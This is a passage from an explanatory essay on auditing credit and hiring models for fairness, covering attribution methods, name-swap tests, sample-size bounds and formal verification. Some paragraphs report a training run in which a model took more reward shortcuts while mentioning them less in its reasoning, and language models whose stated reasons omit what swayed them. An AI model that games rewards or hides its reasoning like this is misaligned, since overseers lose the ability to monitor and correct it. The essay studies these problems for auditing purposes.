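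For an auditor, the theorem matters most for features such as age and income. It does not directly cover a race or sex input with two values, though Bilodeau and colleagues say a similar proof would work for features with more than a few values. It also does not cover LIME. Because it is a worst-case result, it does not show whether the models people train in practice cause this confusion.

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but nobody could have known in advance which ones.

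Correlated features make attribution difficult even for very simple models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves an impossibility result for functions with just one group of correlated features, and a positive result for methods that give the whole group a single attribution. In the postcode example, a joint attribution to race and postcode would avoid dividing the credit between them, but an auditor could no longer use it to tell a lender that uses race from one that doesn't.

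Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model many times instead. If the score can't change faster than the features do, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to test whether 5% changes in ten features can move the score by more than 1%. The test detects such an effect with over 90% probability and gives no false alarms. By their formula, five evaluations would be enough for one feature. Checking the direct effect of a two-valued race input on one applicant's score takes only two.

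### When do explanations save queries?

Explanations clearly help in some cases. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) study an auditor who submits inputs and receives a decision and an explanation for each. She wants to know whether the model is sensitive to a feature, meaning that at least one pair of inputs differing only in that feature gets different decisions. Without explanations, she can test such pairs at random. If 1% of them get different decisions, she needs to test about 300 for a 95% chance of finding one that does.

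With counterfactual explanations, an auditor can check whether a model uses race with a single query if the model is a linear classifier, which approves an applicant when w·x + b is positive. The counterfactual is the closest input with the opposite decision, and it lies straight across the decision boundary, in the direction of w. The difference between the applicant and her counterfactual is therefore proportional to the weights, so if race is the same in both, the weight on race is zero. The proof assumes that every feature can take any numerical value. If a lender records race as 0 or 1, it could return a counterfactual that changes only income, even though race has some weight.

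The benefit depends heavily on the type of explanation. An anchor is a range of inputs around the applicant within which the decision stays the same. In the worst case, anchors reveal nothing beyond the decisions themselves, but with typical anchors the auditor needed less than half as many queries on one dataset of incomes. For decision trees, Yadav and colleagues used the path that leads to each decision. The worst case grows with the number of nodes in the tree, but the average over 1,000 runs was far lower. These are their results for sensitivity to sex:

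| Dataset and depth of tree | Nodes (of which test sex) | Average queries with paths | Average queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income, 9 | 188 (3) | 11 | 248 |
| Adult Income, 15 | 1,158 (31) | 10 | 160 |
| Credit Default, 9 | 234 (3) | 17 | 176 |
| Credit Default, 15 | 1,030 (20) | 54 | 905 |

None of this contradicts Bilodeau and colleagues, because the auditor knows in advance that the model is linear or a tree, and the explanations give her exact information about its parts. A decision path is part of the tree, and a counterfactual for a linear classifier reveals the weights up to a scale factor. The explanations make the audit more efficient by giving her partial access to the model's internals.

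The analysis also assumes that the company answers truthfully. According to Popoola and Sheppard's survey, explanations can be designed to look fair even when the model is unfair.

Even if the answers are honest, finding that the model is not sensitive to race shows only that it meets the narrow version of individual fairness, which the lender in the postcode example also meets. To detect discrimination through postcode, the auditor would have to think of testing it, and would still need to know where each group lives.

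### Explanations as bias detectors

*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) reports a large test of whether explanations identify bias in practice. The test used online comments that mentioned race, gender or religion. Five language models classified each comment as toxic or not, and 16 variants of explanation methods scored how much each word contributed to the result.

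For each comment, Wang and colleagues took the largest contribution of any identity word, such as "Black" or "Muslim", ignoring its sign. They compared this with the comment's individual unfairness, which is the change in the predicted probability when words for another group replace the identity words. If the explanations can detect bias, comments with large contributions from identity words should also have large changes in probability.

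The best methods did find biased predictions. One of them flagged half of a small model's 4,000 predictions on comments about race, choosing those where identity words contributed most. Swapping the group mentioned in a comment changed the predicted probability by an average of 5.02 percentage points for flagged comments and 0.09 for the rest. But the correlation between the flag and the size of the change was only 0.19, so the flag is a poor guide to how biased a particular prediction is.

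Two things limit this success. The method behind those figures uses gradients, which the auditor can calculate only with the model's weights. The best methods that need only queries remove words and rerun the model, which is close to the swap test they are supposed to predict. An auditor who has a list of identity words and can query the model might as well run the swap test itself. Wang and colleagues also found that a method's faithfulness did not determine how well it detected bias, so faithfulness is a poor basis for choosing one. SHAP was among the 16 variants, but they don't list it among the best.

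Explanations did worse at choosing between models. Wang and colleagues ranked standard and debiased versions of each model by their average reliance on identity words, using 500 comments for race and gender and 200 for religion, then checked the ranking against individual unfairness on new comments. No explanation method consistently did as well as measuring unfairness directly on the first set of comments, which put the versions of the larger language models in exactly the right order.

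The explanations predicted differences in error rates between groups no better than chance. That isn't strong evidence against them, because measuring the same differences directly on the first set of comments did no better. The differences may have been too unstable to predict from samples of that size.

The third test used explanations during training. Wang and colleagues added a penalty for relying on identity words, so that the model minimised

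L = L(task) + α L(reliance)

where α sets the strength of the penalty. This consistently reduced differences between groups in the false negative rate, meaning the share of toxic comments that the model missed, usually with little or no loss of accuracy. Its effect on other measures of bias varied. An earlier study by Dimanov and colleagues had been less encouraging, and Wang and colleagues think their own results were better because they chose α with fairness in mind as well as accuracy.

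A developer who uses explanations in this way may make them less useful to an auditor. After training, explanations based on attention (the weights a language model places on different words) became much worse at detecting the remaining bias, especially if the penalty had also used attention. Explanation methods that remove words were largely unaffected. An auditor therefore needs to know which explanations the developer used in training, and should probably rely on a different kind.

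Wang and colleagues left out models that reason in writing before they answer, because the explanation methods mostly attributed the answer to the reasoning instead of the original comment. Many current language models work this way, and their written reasoning is the obvious explanation to look at.

### Do language models mention what changed their answer?

Suppose an auditor changes the name on a loan application from one common among white applicants to one common among Black applicants, and the model's answer changes. She can then check whether the model's stated reasons mention the name or race. The more often they do in such cases, the more she can rely on the reasons alone. If they rarely do, reasons that never mention race don't show that race made no difference.

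Turpin and colleagues tested models with questions designed to elicit stereotypes. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) summarises their finding that the models' written reasoning often justified a stereotyped answer without mentioning the feature that had influenced it. Veldanda also cites Lanham and colleagues, who found that how much models used their written reasoning to reach an answer varied with the task, and that larger models often used it less.

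Asking a model directly doesn't seem to work much better. Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, whether stereotypes had influenced each of its 4,000 predictions on comments about race. It answered yes for 86. Swapping the group changed the probability by an average of only 0.065 points for those 86, compared with 2.59 points for the others, so most of the predictions it flagged had almost no bias. A much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, did somewhat better when it judged the same predictions. It flagged 399, with an average change of 4.42 points compared with 2.35 for the rest, but it still missed most of the bias.

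Qwen3-4B was more informative when asked to list the five words that most influenced its answer. The average change was 3.55 points when the list included an identity word and 1.49 when it did not. The gradient method separated the same predictions far more sharply, with averages of 5.02 and 0.09 points. Both models are weak by the standards of late 2026. Stronger ones may report their reasons more accurately, but that would need testing with the same kind of swap.

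Stated reasons can also vary between groups when the decision doesn't. Veldanda gave five language models a fixed decision on hiring, credit, medical triage or legal risk, and asked them to justify it for two people who differed only in a demographic cue such as a name. Across 400 pairs, the two justifications differed in length by 30 words on average (median 13.5), and they also differed in tone and in how confidently they stated the conclusion. The main comparison doesn't account for which person got the longer or warmer text, so almost any sensitivity to the cue counts as a disparity, and the averages don't show that one group consistently fared worse. Still, an auditor can't infer from a refusal's curt tone that the decision was biased.

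Training can make a model's written reasons less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates the effect of training that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning, using a small run that was not part of any production model. The model could take shortcuts, meaning ways to get a good grade without doing the task as intended. During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs are a fair measure of how many shortcuts the model took, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled.

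In a comparable run without this pressure, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, so the pressure on the reasoning was probably the cause. The shortcuts had nothing to do with race or sex. But a lender that penalises a model for mentioning race in its reasoning applies similar pressure, and could end up with a model that still responds to race but no longer mentions it. An auditor who plans to rely on written reasons should ask whether the developer rewarded or penalised the model for what those reasons said.

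## How much can be settled by testing outputs?

An auditor who distrusts explanations may not need a model's weights, because she can often measure its decisions directly. Sometimes she doesn't even need to query the model. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights investigated an algorithm that the Dutch tax administration used to detect fraud in childcare allowance claims. According to *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025), the institute had only confusion matrices for each gender, which count a model's correct and incorrect predictions. Its analysis still served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government.

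### Are queries enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that query access is not enough for a rigorous audit and list five of its limitations. Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms, responded to each limitation in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe. She thinks an audit should establish whether a system harms people, and that someone else should find out why.

| Limitation of query access | O'Neil's reply |
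|---|---|
| Nobody can try every input, so auditors pick test inputs by rules of thumb and miss unusual failures. | She uses all the historical data she can get, which shows how the system treated real people. |
| Auditors can't study parts of the system separately, such as a filter on its inputs. | True, but an audit should find out whether something is going wrong, not where. |
| Results can mislead, because a system can pass statistical tests for discrimination while its reasoning is biased. | The reasoning doesn't matter if the system consistently passes a good set of tests. |
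| Methods that explain a model from the outside are often unreliable. | True, but explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense, so auditors should test for harm instead. |
| Query results give little help with fixing a problem. | True, but an auditor who also fixes problems has a conflict of interest. |

O'Neil is right about the choice of inputs when the audit measures the demographic parity gap among past applicants. An auditor can calculate that gap exactly from a lender's complete records, without inventing any applicants. But a new model has no records, and New York City's law requires an audit before first use. Records also can't show how the model would treat kinds of people who have never applied. The objection is stronger for individual fairness, because a single pair of applicants can violate it.

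O'Neil also has the better argument about separate components, because applicants receive the decision of the whole system. An auditor who tested only the scoring model could miss discrimination by a filter in front of it. But two biases can cancel out in the final decisions. If the filter removes more people from group 1 and the scoring model favours the group 1 applicants who remain, the two groups' approval rates may match until the lender replaces the filter. An auditor who sees only final decisions would have to repeat the test after every change of this kind.

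The main disagreement is about biased reasoning. In the earlier zip-code example, a bank brings its parity gap to zero by also approving people who would probably turn down a loan. The larger set of tests that O'Neil suggests could catch this, because comparing the loans people actually took out would show a difference. But someone has to think of that test, and reading the model would give an auditor the idea. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the tests can change the model's answers on the test cases without fixing the flaw. Genuine historical records offer some protection, because the lender made the recorded decisions before the audit.

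The other two limitations matter less for a fairness guarantee. Unreliable explanations affect explanation-based audits, not output tests. Help with repairs is useful to the lender but doesn't strengthen the evidence of a gap. That help matters later, when the lender tries to fix the gap, because retraining a model on the cases it failed may not remove the underlying problem. The auditor would need to test the repaired model on new cases.

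Casper and colleagues also claim more generally that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. This is true, but the single assumption that the auditor's sample is random provides much of what is needed for a guarantee about the parity gap.

### How many decisions does an auditor need?

Suppose an auditor picks n applicants at random from each group and records the model's decisions. She estimates the difference in approval rates, D, by subtracting one group's approval rate in the sample from the other's. This estimate, D̂, is a sum of 2n independent terms, one per applicant, and each decision can change it by at most 1/n.

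Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far such a sum can stray from its expected value. If term i has a range of cᵢ, the sum misses by e or more with probability at most 2 exp(−2e² / Σcᵢ²). Here Σcᵢ² = 2n × (1/n)² = 2/n, so

P(|D̂ − D| ≥ e) ≤ 2 exp(−n e²)

The parity gap Δ is the absolute value of D. Taking absolute values can't increase the error, so the same bound applies to Δ. For 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be 0.05, which gives n = ln(40) / e².

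| Margin of error | People per group, by this bound | People per group, by the normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 370 | 190 |
| 5 points | 1,480 | 770 |
| 2 points | 9,220 | 4,800 |
| 1 point | 36,900 | 19,200 |

The last column uses the textbook formula and assumes approval rates near 50%, which is the worst case. The formula is an approximation, whereas the bound holds exactly for any sample size. To certify that the gap is below 5 points, the auditor needs the measured gap plus the margin of error to be below 5. With 9,220 people per group, a measured gap of less than 3 points would be enough.

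None of this depends on the type of model. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) audits language models using only pairs of queries and answers, and notes that the approach extends to other measures defined as a difference between two conditional probabilities of an output. Equal opportunity is one of these measures, but it needs more data because it counts only applicants who would repay. In the invented lending table earlier, only 40% of group 1 would repay, so finding 1,480 people who would repay takes about 3,700 applicants from that group.

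Auditors often have much less data. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of a model that predicts reoffending. When the true difference between Black and white people was 7 points, over 10% of samples of 1,000 people, and 25% of samples of 500, showed a difference in the wrong direction. For one fixed model, sampling error should reverse the difference in fewer than 2% of samples of 1,000. The rate was probably higher partly because the simulation retrained the model on many different splits of the data and resampled each sample.

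They also found that an auditor who reruns a model on records that lack one important feature can reach the wrong conclusion. Protecting individuals' privacy was less of an obstacle than companies might suggest. With data on 1,000 people, a company could add a moderate amount of random noise to each group's totals, and the auditor would still very rarely misread the result.

#### Small groups and close calls

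The bound is much weaker for small groups. If one group has 50 people and the other is very large, the margin of error is about 19 points. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculated the smallest group for which a test can show a disadvantage. If a lender refuses 90% of applicants overall, a subgroup needs at least 35 members, and at that size the test shows a disadvantage only if the lender refuses all of them. A simple calculation gives the same answer. If each of the 35 had a 90% chance of refusal, the lender would refuse all of them with probability 0.9³⁵, or about 2.5%, which is the cutoff on each side of a two-sided 5% test.

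This matters most for combinations of attributes, such as older Asian women, because each extra attribute makes the groups smaller and more numerous. An auditor who tests 100 subgroups at the 5% level should expect about five false alarms even if the model treats them all alike. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes counting only the part of a disparity that sampling noise can't explain. If the measured gap is 12 points and the confidence interval runs from 4 to 20, the gap counts as 4 points. This reduces false alarms, but a score of zero isn't evidence of fairness, since an audit with very few people in each subgroup would nearly always produce that score.

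A result close to the pass mark can also change for reasons unrelated to sampling. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) reran audits of the same models with different numerical settings, such as lower-precision arithmetic. The pass mark was a gap of 5 points. The verdict changed in 6 of the 17 cases where the 95% interval contained the pass mark, and in none of the 43 where it didn't. Findings that a gap was reliably small were less secure than the verdicts. One model had a gap of 3.9 points, with an interval from 3.2 to 4.6, but after compression the auditor could no longer show with 95% confidence that its gap was under 5. An auditor should therefore use the numerical settings the lender uses in practice.

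#### New applicants and untested inputs

A change in who applies can greatly change the gap in approval rates between groups. If a share t of the applicants in each group changes, each approval rate can move by up to t, and the gap by up to 2t. If 5% of each group are new kinds of applicants, a gap of 2 percentage points could in theory grow to 12. This is unlikely, because the model would have to approve all the newcomers in one group and refuse all those in the other, but the original sample can't rule it out. O'Neil accepts that systems need constant monitoring because things change in unexpected ways.

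An average can also hide rare failures. Suppose an auditor tests n random pairs of applications that differ only in race, and the model gives the same decision within every pair. She can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/n of all such pairs get different decisions. With 3,000 pairs the limit is 0.1%, so a lender with a million applicants could still have a thousand whose decisions would change if their race were different. The narrow version of individual fairness allows no such cases, and testing more random pairs lowers the limit but never to zero.

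### What does internal access add?

Goyal and colleagues measured how much an auditor gains from seeing a model's internals as well as its outputs. They trained 1,650 small classifiers, each on 5,000 invented people with five attributes, including group membership. They rewarded or penalised differences between the groups during training to produce a wide range of parity gaps.

The auditor was another neural network, which estimated a classifier's gap using 4 to 100 queries and the classifier's responses to them. At the lowest level of access, each response was only a yes or no. Higher levels added the raw score and then the three hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output. Goyal and colleagues trained the auditor on 1,155 classifiers with known gaps and measured its average error on 253 others.

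| What the auditor got more of | Fall in the average error |
|---|---|
| Access to internals | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Queries | 0.04 to 0.10 |
| Computing power (a larger auditing network) | 0.02 to 0.10 |

A fall of 0.01 is one percentage point. The query figures are for auditing networks with at least 10,000 parameters, because very small ones couldn't make full use of the extra data. With 100 queries and a large network, the yes-or-no answers alone gave fairly accurate estimates.

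The experiment may even overstate the value of internals, because real auditors rarely have a thousand similar models with known gaps to learn from. Without them, an auditor would subtract one group's approval rate from the other's, which doesn't require access to hidden layers.

The results were very different when the auditor had to catch a dishonest developer. Goyal and colleagues trained another 1,500 small classifiers and had the developer sometimes report the model's response for a different person than the one in the query. To make the false response plausible, they chose a similar person who got the opposite decision with about the same confidence. The auditor saw one query and its reported response at a time and had to say whether the response was genuine.

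The auditor's score is its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random false response as more suspicious than a random genuine one. From predictions alone, the AUROC was about 0.50, the same as guessing, however many queries or parameters the auditor had, because a bare "approved" doesn't show which applicant it belongs to. On average across the different amounts of data and computing power, access to the model's raw score added 0.08 to the AUROC, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. The first layer probably helps because it retains more information about the input. Full access therefore raised the average AUROC to roughly 0.69, which is clearly better than guessing but far from reliable detection.

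In this experiment, the auditor saw genuine hidden-layer activations, but for the wrong person. A developer who also invented plausible activations would be harder to catch. But an auditor without internal access could do more than study single answers, for example by comparing the reported decisions with the letters applicants received.

Both experiments used tiny models and synthetic data, so the exact figures may not carry over to a bank's credit model. In a third experiment, Goyal and colleagues tested whether an auditor can tell when a large language model is lying, using four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Internal access helped again. An auditor with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 of an auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. But with full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds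 of lies the auditor hadn't trained on, and for some of these, more access lowered the score. A detector trained on one kind of dishonesty therefore may not catch a lender's false answers about race.

### Changing only the name

Paired tests, such as the name swap described earlier, isolate a model's response to race by changing only the name or the stated group. Comparing approval rates can't do this, because the groups may also differ in income, debts and postcode. Researchers adapted the method from field experiments in which employers received fictitious applications under different names.

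Pairs also need less data, because the two applications share everything that would otherwise add noise. If the name changes the decision in 5% of pairs, 1,480 pairs estimate the average effect to within about 1.1 points. Two separate groups of 1,480 people would give a margin of up to 3.6 points by the same approximation. But the test measures only the response to the name. The lender that decides on postcode alone would pass, despite its 90-point parity gap. Names can also suggest social class, so reading the result as an effect of race requires causal assumptions.

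For language models, paired tests have given contradictory results. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) lists eight earlier studies. Two found that models favoured women or ethnic minorities, four found the opposite, and in two the direction varied. Two of the eight studied only GPT-3.5. In one study, the same models preferred female names when choosing among job candidates but gave women lower salaries when considering candidates one at a time.

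Lukk suspected that the format of the test was responsible. He gave 14 models requests for financial help with medical bills, rent or education, under names that signalled race and gender. The models favoured minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time, but put some minority groups lower when they ranked requests side by side. He also asked the models to divide $10,000 among several people. When the requests differed only in the name, the models mostly split the money equally, and the average racial disparity was $36. The disparity rose to $121 when the requests also described different situations, which made the test less obvious.

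In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) checked whether the reversal between rating and ranking also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent language models. For each field, they combined 12 profiles with 40 names and asked for a rating from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four candidates.

The reversal did not appear. None of the 36 planned demographic comparisons was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the models shortlisted Black candidates 0.2 percentage points less often than white candidates, with a 95% interval from 0.5 points less to 0.2 points more. They rated Black candidates 0.05 points higher on the five-point scale, about half the effect Lukk found.

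The order of the candidates mattered about as much as their names. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect on rankings was 0.049. The difference between the two effects is within sampling error, so the paper's title somewhat overstates the result. Still, an auditor who always lists white candidates first may mistake an effect of position for one of race.

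The most obvious paired test, in which the candidates differed only in their names, produced no information about rankings because the models ranked the candidates as equal every time. They did the same when the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties are not evidence of caution about race. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked the models what these requests were for, 89% of the answers described a test of fairness or bias, compared with only 2% for requests that mixed stronger and weaker profiles. Auditors should probably prefer the mixed format, although it needs more data. In lending and triage, even this study was too small to rule out a ranking penalty as large as the biggest one Lukk reported.

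#### Wording and context

Rewording the instructions made a difference of about 0.01 points when Black and white names were paired with the same applications. An earlier check had seemed to show a difference of 0.32 points, but Vohra and Ravikiran noticed that it had paired the names with different applications. They tested only two paraphrases in one field, but found no sign that small changes of wording matter.

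Larger changes to the prompt can affect the results a great deal. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, began with simple hiring tests in which the prompt told models not to discriminate, and found very little bias. When they added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. Removing names didn't fully remove the bias, because the models also responded to colleges, such as Morehouse College, whose students are mostly Black.

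Vohra and Ravikiran used newer models but kept their prompts minimal, so their result doesn't show that this problem has gone away. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models favoured women in a Japanese corporate setting, even when the prompt told them to ignore the candidate's name and gender. An auditor can therefore test an employer's own prompt with realistic applications, but the result covers only that combination of model and prompt and can't clear the model for hiring in general. Even then, tests that intervene on a model's activations can give different results from name swaps.

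### Choosing which queries to send

Accuracy depends heavily on the number of queries, so an auditor who can make only a few might try to choose more informative ones. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for doing this with language models that give scores. The method estimates how much better a model ranks cases in one group than in another. For toxic comments, ranking quality within each group is the chance that the model scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one.

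The auditor starts with a large pool of cases for which she knows the correct label and the group, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Query the model on a small, balanced set of cases.
2. Train two small stand-in models that both roughly reproduce the scores so far. Make the gap between groups as large as possible in one and as small as possible in the other.
3. Treat the two gaps as the upper and lower limits for the true gap.
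4. Query the model on the cases where the stand-ins disagree most, and repeat until the limits are close together.

Hartmann and colleagues compared this with stratified sampling, which draws cases at random within each group.

| Task | Average error to reach | Queries with the active method | Queries with stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Toxic comments | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
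| Professions from biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| Professions from biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The method reduced queries most on a model in which Hartmann and colleagues had planted a severe bias. The test on biographies is more realistic because it used GPT-4.1-mini, an unaltered commercial model. In that test, the method needed about a fifth as many queries for the stricter target and about 70% as many for the looser one.

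Hoeffding's bound holds for any model, but the active method's limits are reliable only if a stand-in can imitate the audited model closely enough and the training finds the most extreme gaps. Hartmann and colleagues found that their stand-ins imitated the model reliably only after roughly 500 to 750 queries, more than the active method needed in any row of the table. They also worked out how many queries the method needed by comparing each estimate with the true gap, which a real auditor doesn't know. She would have to stop when the limits are close together, and those limits could be wrong. If she needs a guarantee, she could use the active method to look for a gap with few queries, and then measure that gap on a fresh random sample.

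## What can an auditor prove by reading the model itself?

Output tests estimate how a model treats a sample of people. With the weights, an auditor can sometimes work out how it would treat everyone, including people who will never apply. The easiest case is a lender that gives each applicant a score

s = w·x + 0.3 × A

and approves those whose score is at least t. A is 0 or 1, and w·x is the part of the score that comes from income, debts and other features. Changing A from 0 to 1 always adds 0.3, so it changes the decision for exactly those applicants with

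t − 0.3 ≤ w·x < t

If t is 2, an applicant whose other features give w·x = 1.8 gets the loan when A is 1 but not when A is 0. An applicant with w·x = 1.6 is refused either way. The auditor needs data on applicants to say how many people this affects. She also needs to know which values w·x can take. If w·x is always a multiple of 0.5, no applicant can fall between 1.7 and 2, so the weight of 0.3 never changes a decision.

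If the lender returned scores, an auditor without the weights could find the 0.3 with two queries. But in most neural networks such a figure varies between applicants, so she would need to read the formula to know that here it is the same for all of them.

### Checking a neural network

Kim, Wang and Wang (2024), in *FairQuant*, illustrate this with a tiny network for hiring. Its inputs are an interview score q from 1 to 5, years of experience e from 0 to 5, and gender A (0 for a woman, 1 for a man). It has two hidden neurons:

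h₁ = max(0, 2q + 1.2e + 0.5A)

h₂ = max(0, −0.2q + 0.4e + 0.7A)

The output is 0.2h₁ − h₂, and the network hires anyone whose output is above zero. The max(0, …) is a ReLU, a common component that switches a neuron off when its sum is negative. If h₂ is on for both a woman and a man with the same q and e, the man's output is 0.6 lower. If h₂ is off for the woman, the difference is smaller, so the auditor can't read the effect of gender from any single weight.

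There are only 30 combinations of q and e, so she can check them all. In 24 of them, a woman and a man get the same decision. In the other six, the network hires the woman and rejects the man. For example, with an interview score of 1 and three years of experience, the output is 0.12 for a woman and −0.48 for a man.

Realistic models have too many possible inputs to check one by one. One credit-risk network that Kim and colleagues examined has over 435 trillion. Verification software therefore treats the whole domain as a single problem. It takes two copies of the network, requires their inputs to agree on everything except A, and uses a solver to check whether the two decisions can differ. *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models* (2020) presented what it described as the first technique for proving individual fairness, and *Fairify* (2022) applied this kind of reasoning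 to neural networks.

If the solver finishes, the auditor has either a proof of fairness or a pair of people whom the model treats differently. But each ReLU can be on or off, so a network with 50 of them has up to about 10¹⁵ patterns to consider. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* identifies this exponential growth as the main obstacle to broader verification.

FairQuant, the method of Kim and colleagues, avoids most of these patterns by working with ranges:

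1. Take a block of the input domain, such as everyone with an interview score of 4 or 5, and make one version for women and one for men.
2. For each version, calculate a range that is certain to contain all of the network's outputs.
3. If both ranges are above zero, or both are below it, gender makes no difference to any decision in the block, so the block is certified. If one range is above zero and the other below, gender changes every decision in the block. In all other cases the block is undecided.
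4. Split each undecided block in two along the feature that seems to influence the output most, and repeat.

For the hiring network as a whole, the ranges are −0.2 to 2.64 for women and −0.8 to 2.37 for men. Both include zero, so the first attempt is undecided. For interview scores of 4 and 5, the ranges are 1.49 to 2.65 for women and 1.0 to 2.36 for men. Both are above zero, which certifies 12 of the 30 combinations. Another split certifies the combinations with a score of 3. All six unfair pairs have scores of 1 or 2.

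Combining separate ranges for h₁ and h₂ can make the output's range too wide. For men with scores of 4 or 5, h₁ is at least 8.5 and h₂ is at most 1.9. Together, these bounds give a lowest output of 0.2 × 8.5 − 1.9 = −0.2, which would leave the block undecided. But no man has both values, because h₁ is 8.5 only for a man with no experience and h₂ is 1.9 only for one with five years. Kim and colleagues reduce this problem by carrying formulas in q and e through the network instead of numbers.

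FairQuant stops splitting a block once it is about a millionth of the domain, or earlier if the block is small and random sampling finds an unfair pair in it. In both cases, FairQuant counts the block as undecided.

### How far verification has got

Kim and colleagues used a computer with 4 GB of memory to test 32 networks trained on four public datasets. The certified share is the fraction of the input domain for which they proved that the protected attribute makes no difference.

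| Data and protected attribute | Networks | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Time | Certified share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing, age | 8 | 16 | 18 to 300 | 0.4 to 71 seconds | 84% to 96% |
| German credit, age | 5 | 20 | 9 to 124 | 0.3 to 32 seconds | 33% to 99.8% |
| Adult income, gender | 12 | 13 | 10 to 200 | 0.9 seconds to 8 minutes | 19% to 91% |
| COMPAS data, race | 7 | 6 | 24 to 10,000 | 0.01 to 101 seconds | 97% to 98% |

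The method found unfair pairs in all 32 networks. These included the 25 from Fairify's tests, so the six that those tests had left undecided were unfair too.

The method is less scalable than the figure of 10,000 neurons suggests, because that network had only six inputs, which leaves little to split. A network with 128 neurons and 13 inputs took longer, about four minutes, and the method left 81% of its domain undecided.

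The certified share is a proven minimum, but it counts every combination of inputs equally. If a model is certified on 98% of combinations, most real applicants could still belong to the other 2%. Kim and colleagues say the method could weight combinations by how common they are, which would require data on the population. An unfair pair may also include unrealistic people, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. Fairify lets an auditor add constraints to exclude them.

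*Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gave an optimisation solver an exact description of 20 networks with 10 to 318 neurons. The paper counted a pair as unfair if the two scores differed by more than 5 percentage points. The solver found unfair pairs in 18 networks, and in 13 of these it took under six seconds on average to find the first. The paper describes the other two networks as certified, but its results show that Fairify found unfair pairs in both. The solver had a 100-second limit, so it may have run out of time. An auditor who receives a certificate should ask whether the search was complete.

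*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the limit of exact methods like this at a few thousand ReLU neurons. Some newer verifiers can handle tens of thousands, but they mostly check robustness, meaning whether small changes to one given input alter its classification. Fairness over a whole domain is harder to prove. Language models are far larger still, and they don't take race as a separate input. A letter can suggest race through a name, a school or a turn of phrase, so nobody can state exactly what it means to change A and nothing else.

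Many models that make decisions about people, however, are not neural networks. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) points out that practitioners often prefer combinations of decision trees for tabular data. These are easier to check because they divide the possible inputs into boxes and give everyone in a box the same decision. *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers* (2022) explains that an unfair pair exists wherever two boxes have different decisions but overlap on every feature except the protected one. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) counts the regions in which changing chosen features can flip the output.

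A developer can also try to make a network provably fair. Zhang and Sun start with a provably fair but not yet accurate network and train it in a way that preserves that fairness. Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, modify an unfair network until they can prove fairness for a chosen list of people and everyone who differs from someone on the list only in protected attributes. Measured fairness also improved by an average of 96% on the full datasets and 93% across the input domain, but the proof does not cover these wider improvements.

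(A verifier normally needs the weights, although *Certified but Private* (2026) presents cryptographic proofs that let a company keep them secret.)

Even a proof of individual fairness does not determine the demographic parity gap, because the gap depends on who applies. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply to the hiring network at every combination of q and e. The network then hires 93% of the women and 73% of the men. If instead every woman had an interview score of 1 and five years of experience, and every man had a score of 5, the same network would hire none of the women and all of the men. To prove anything about group gaps, a verifier also needs a model of the population or samples from it.

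### Proxy use

A proof of this kind can also miss proxy use, because a model that never receives A passes automatically. To define proxy use exactly, Datta and colleagues treat the model as a program and split it into a step and the rest of the program, which takes the step's result as an input. There is proxy use if the step meets two conditions:

- In the population, its result predicts the protected attribute, and the protected attribute predicts its result.
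- Changing its result while holding the other inputs fixed can change the decision.

The first condition has to hold in both directions. A full zip code may predict race perfectly, but race doesn't predict which of many zip codes someone lives in, so the full zip code is not a proxy. If it were, almost any use of an address would count as proxy use.

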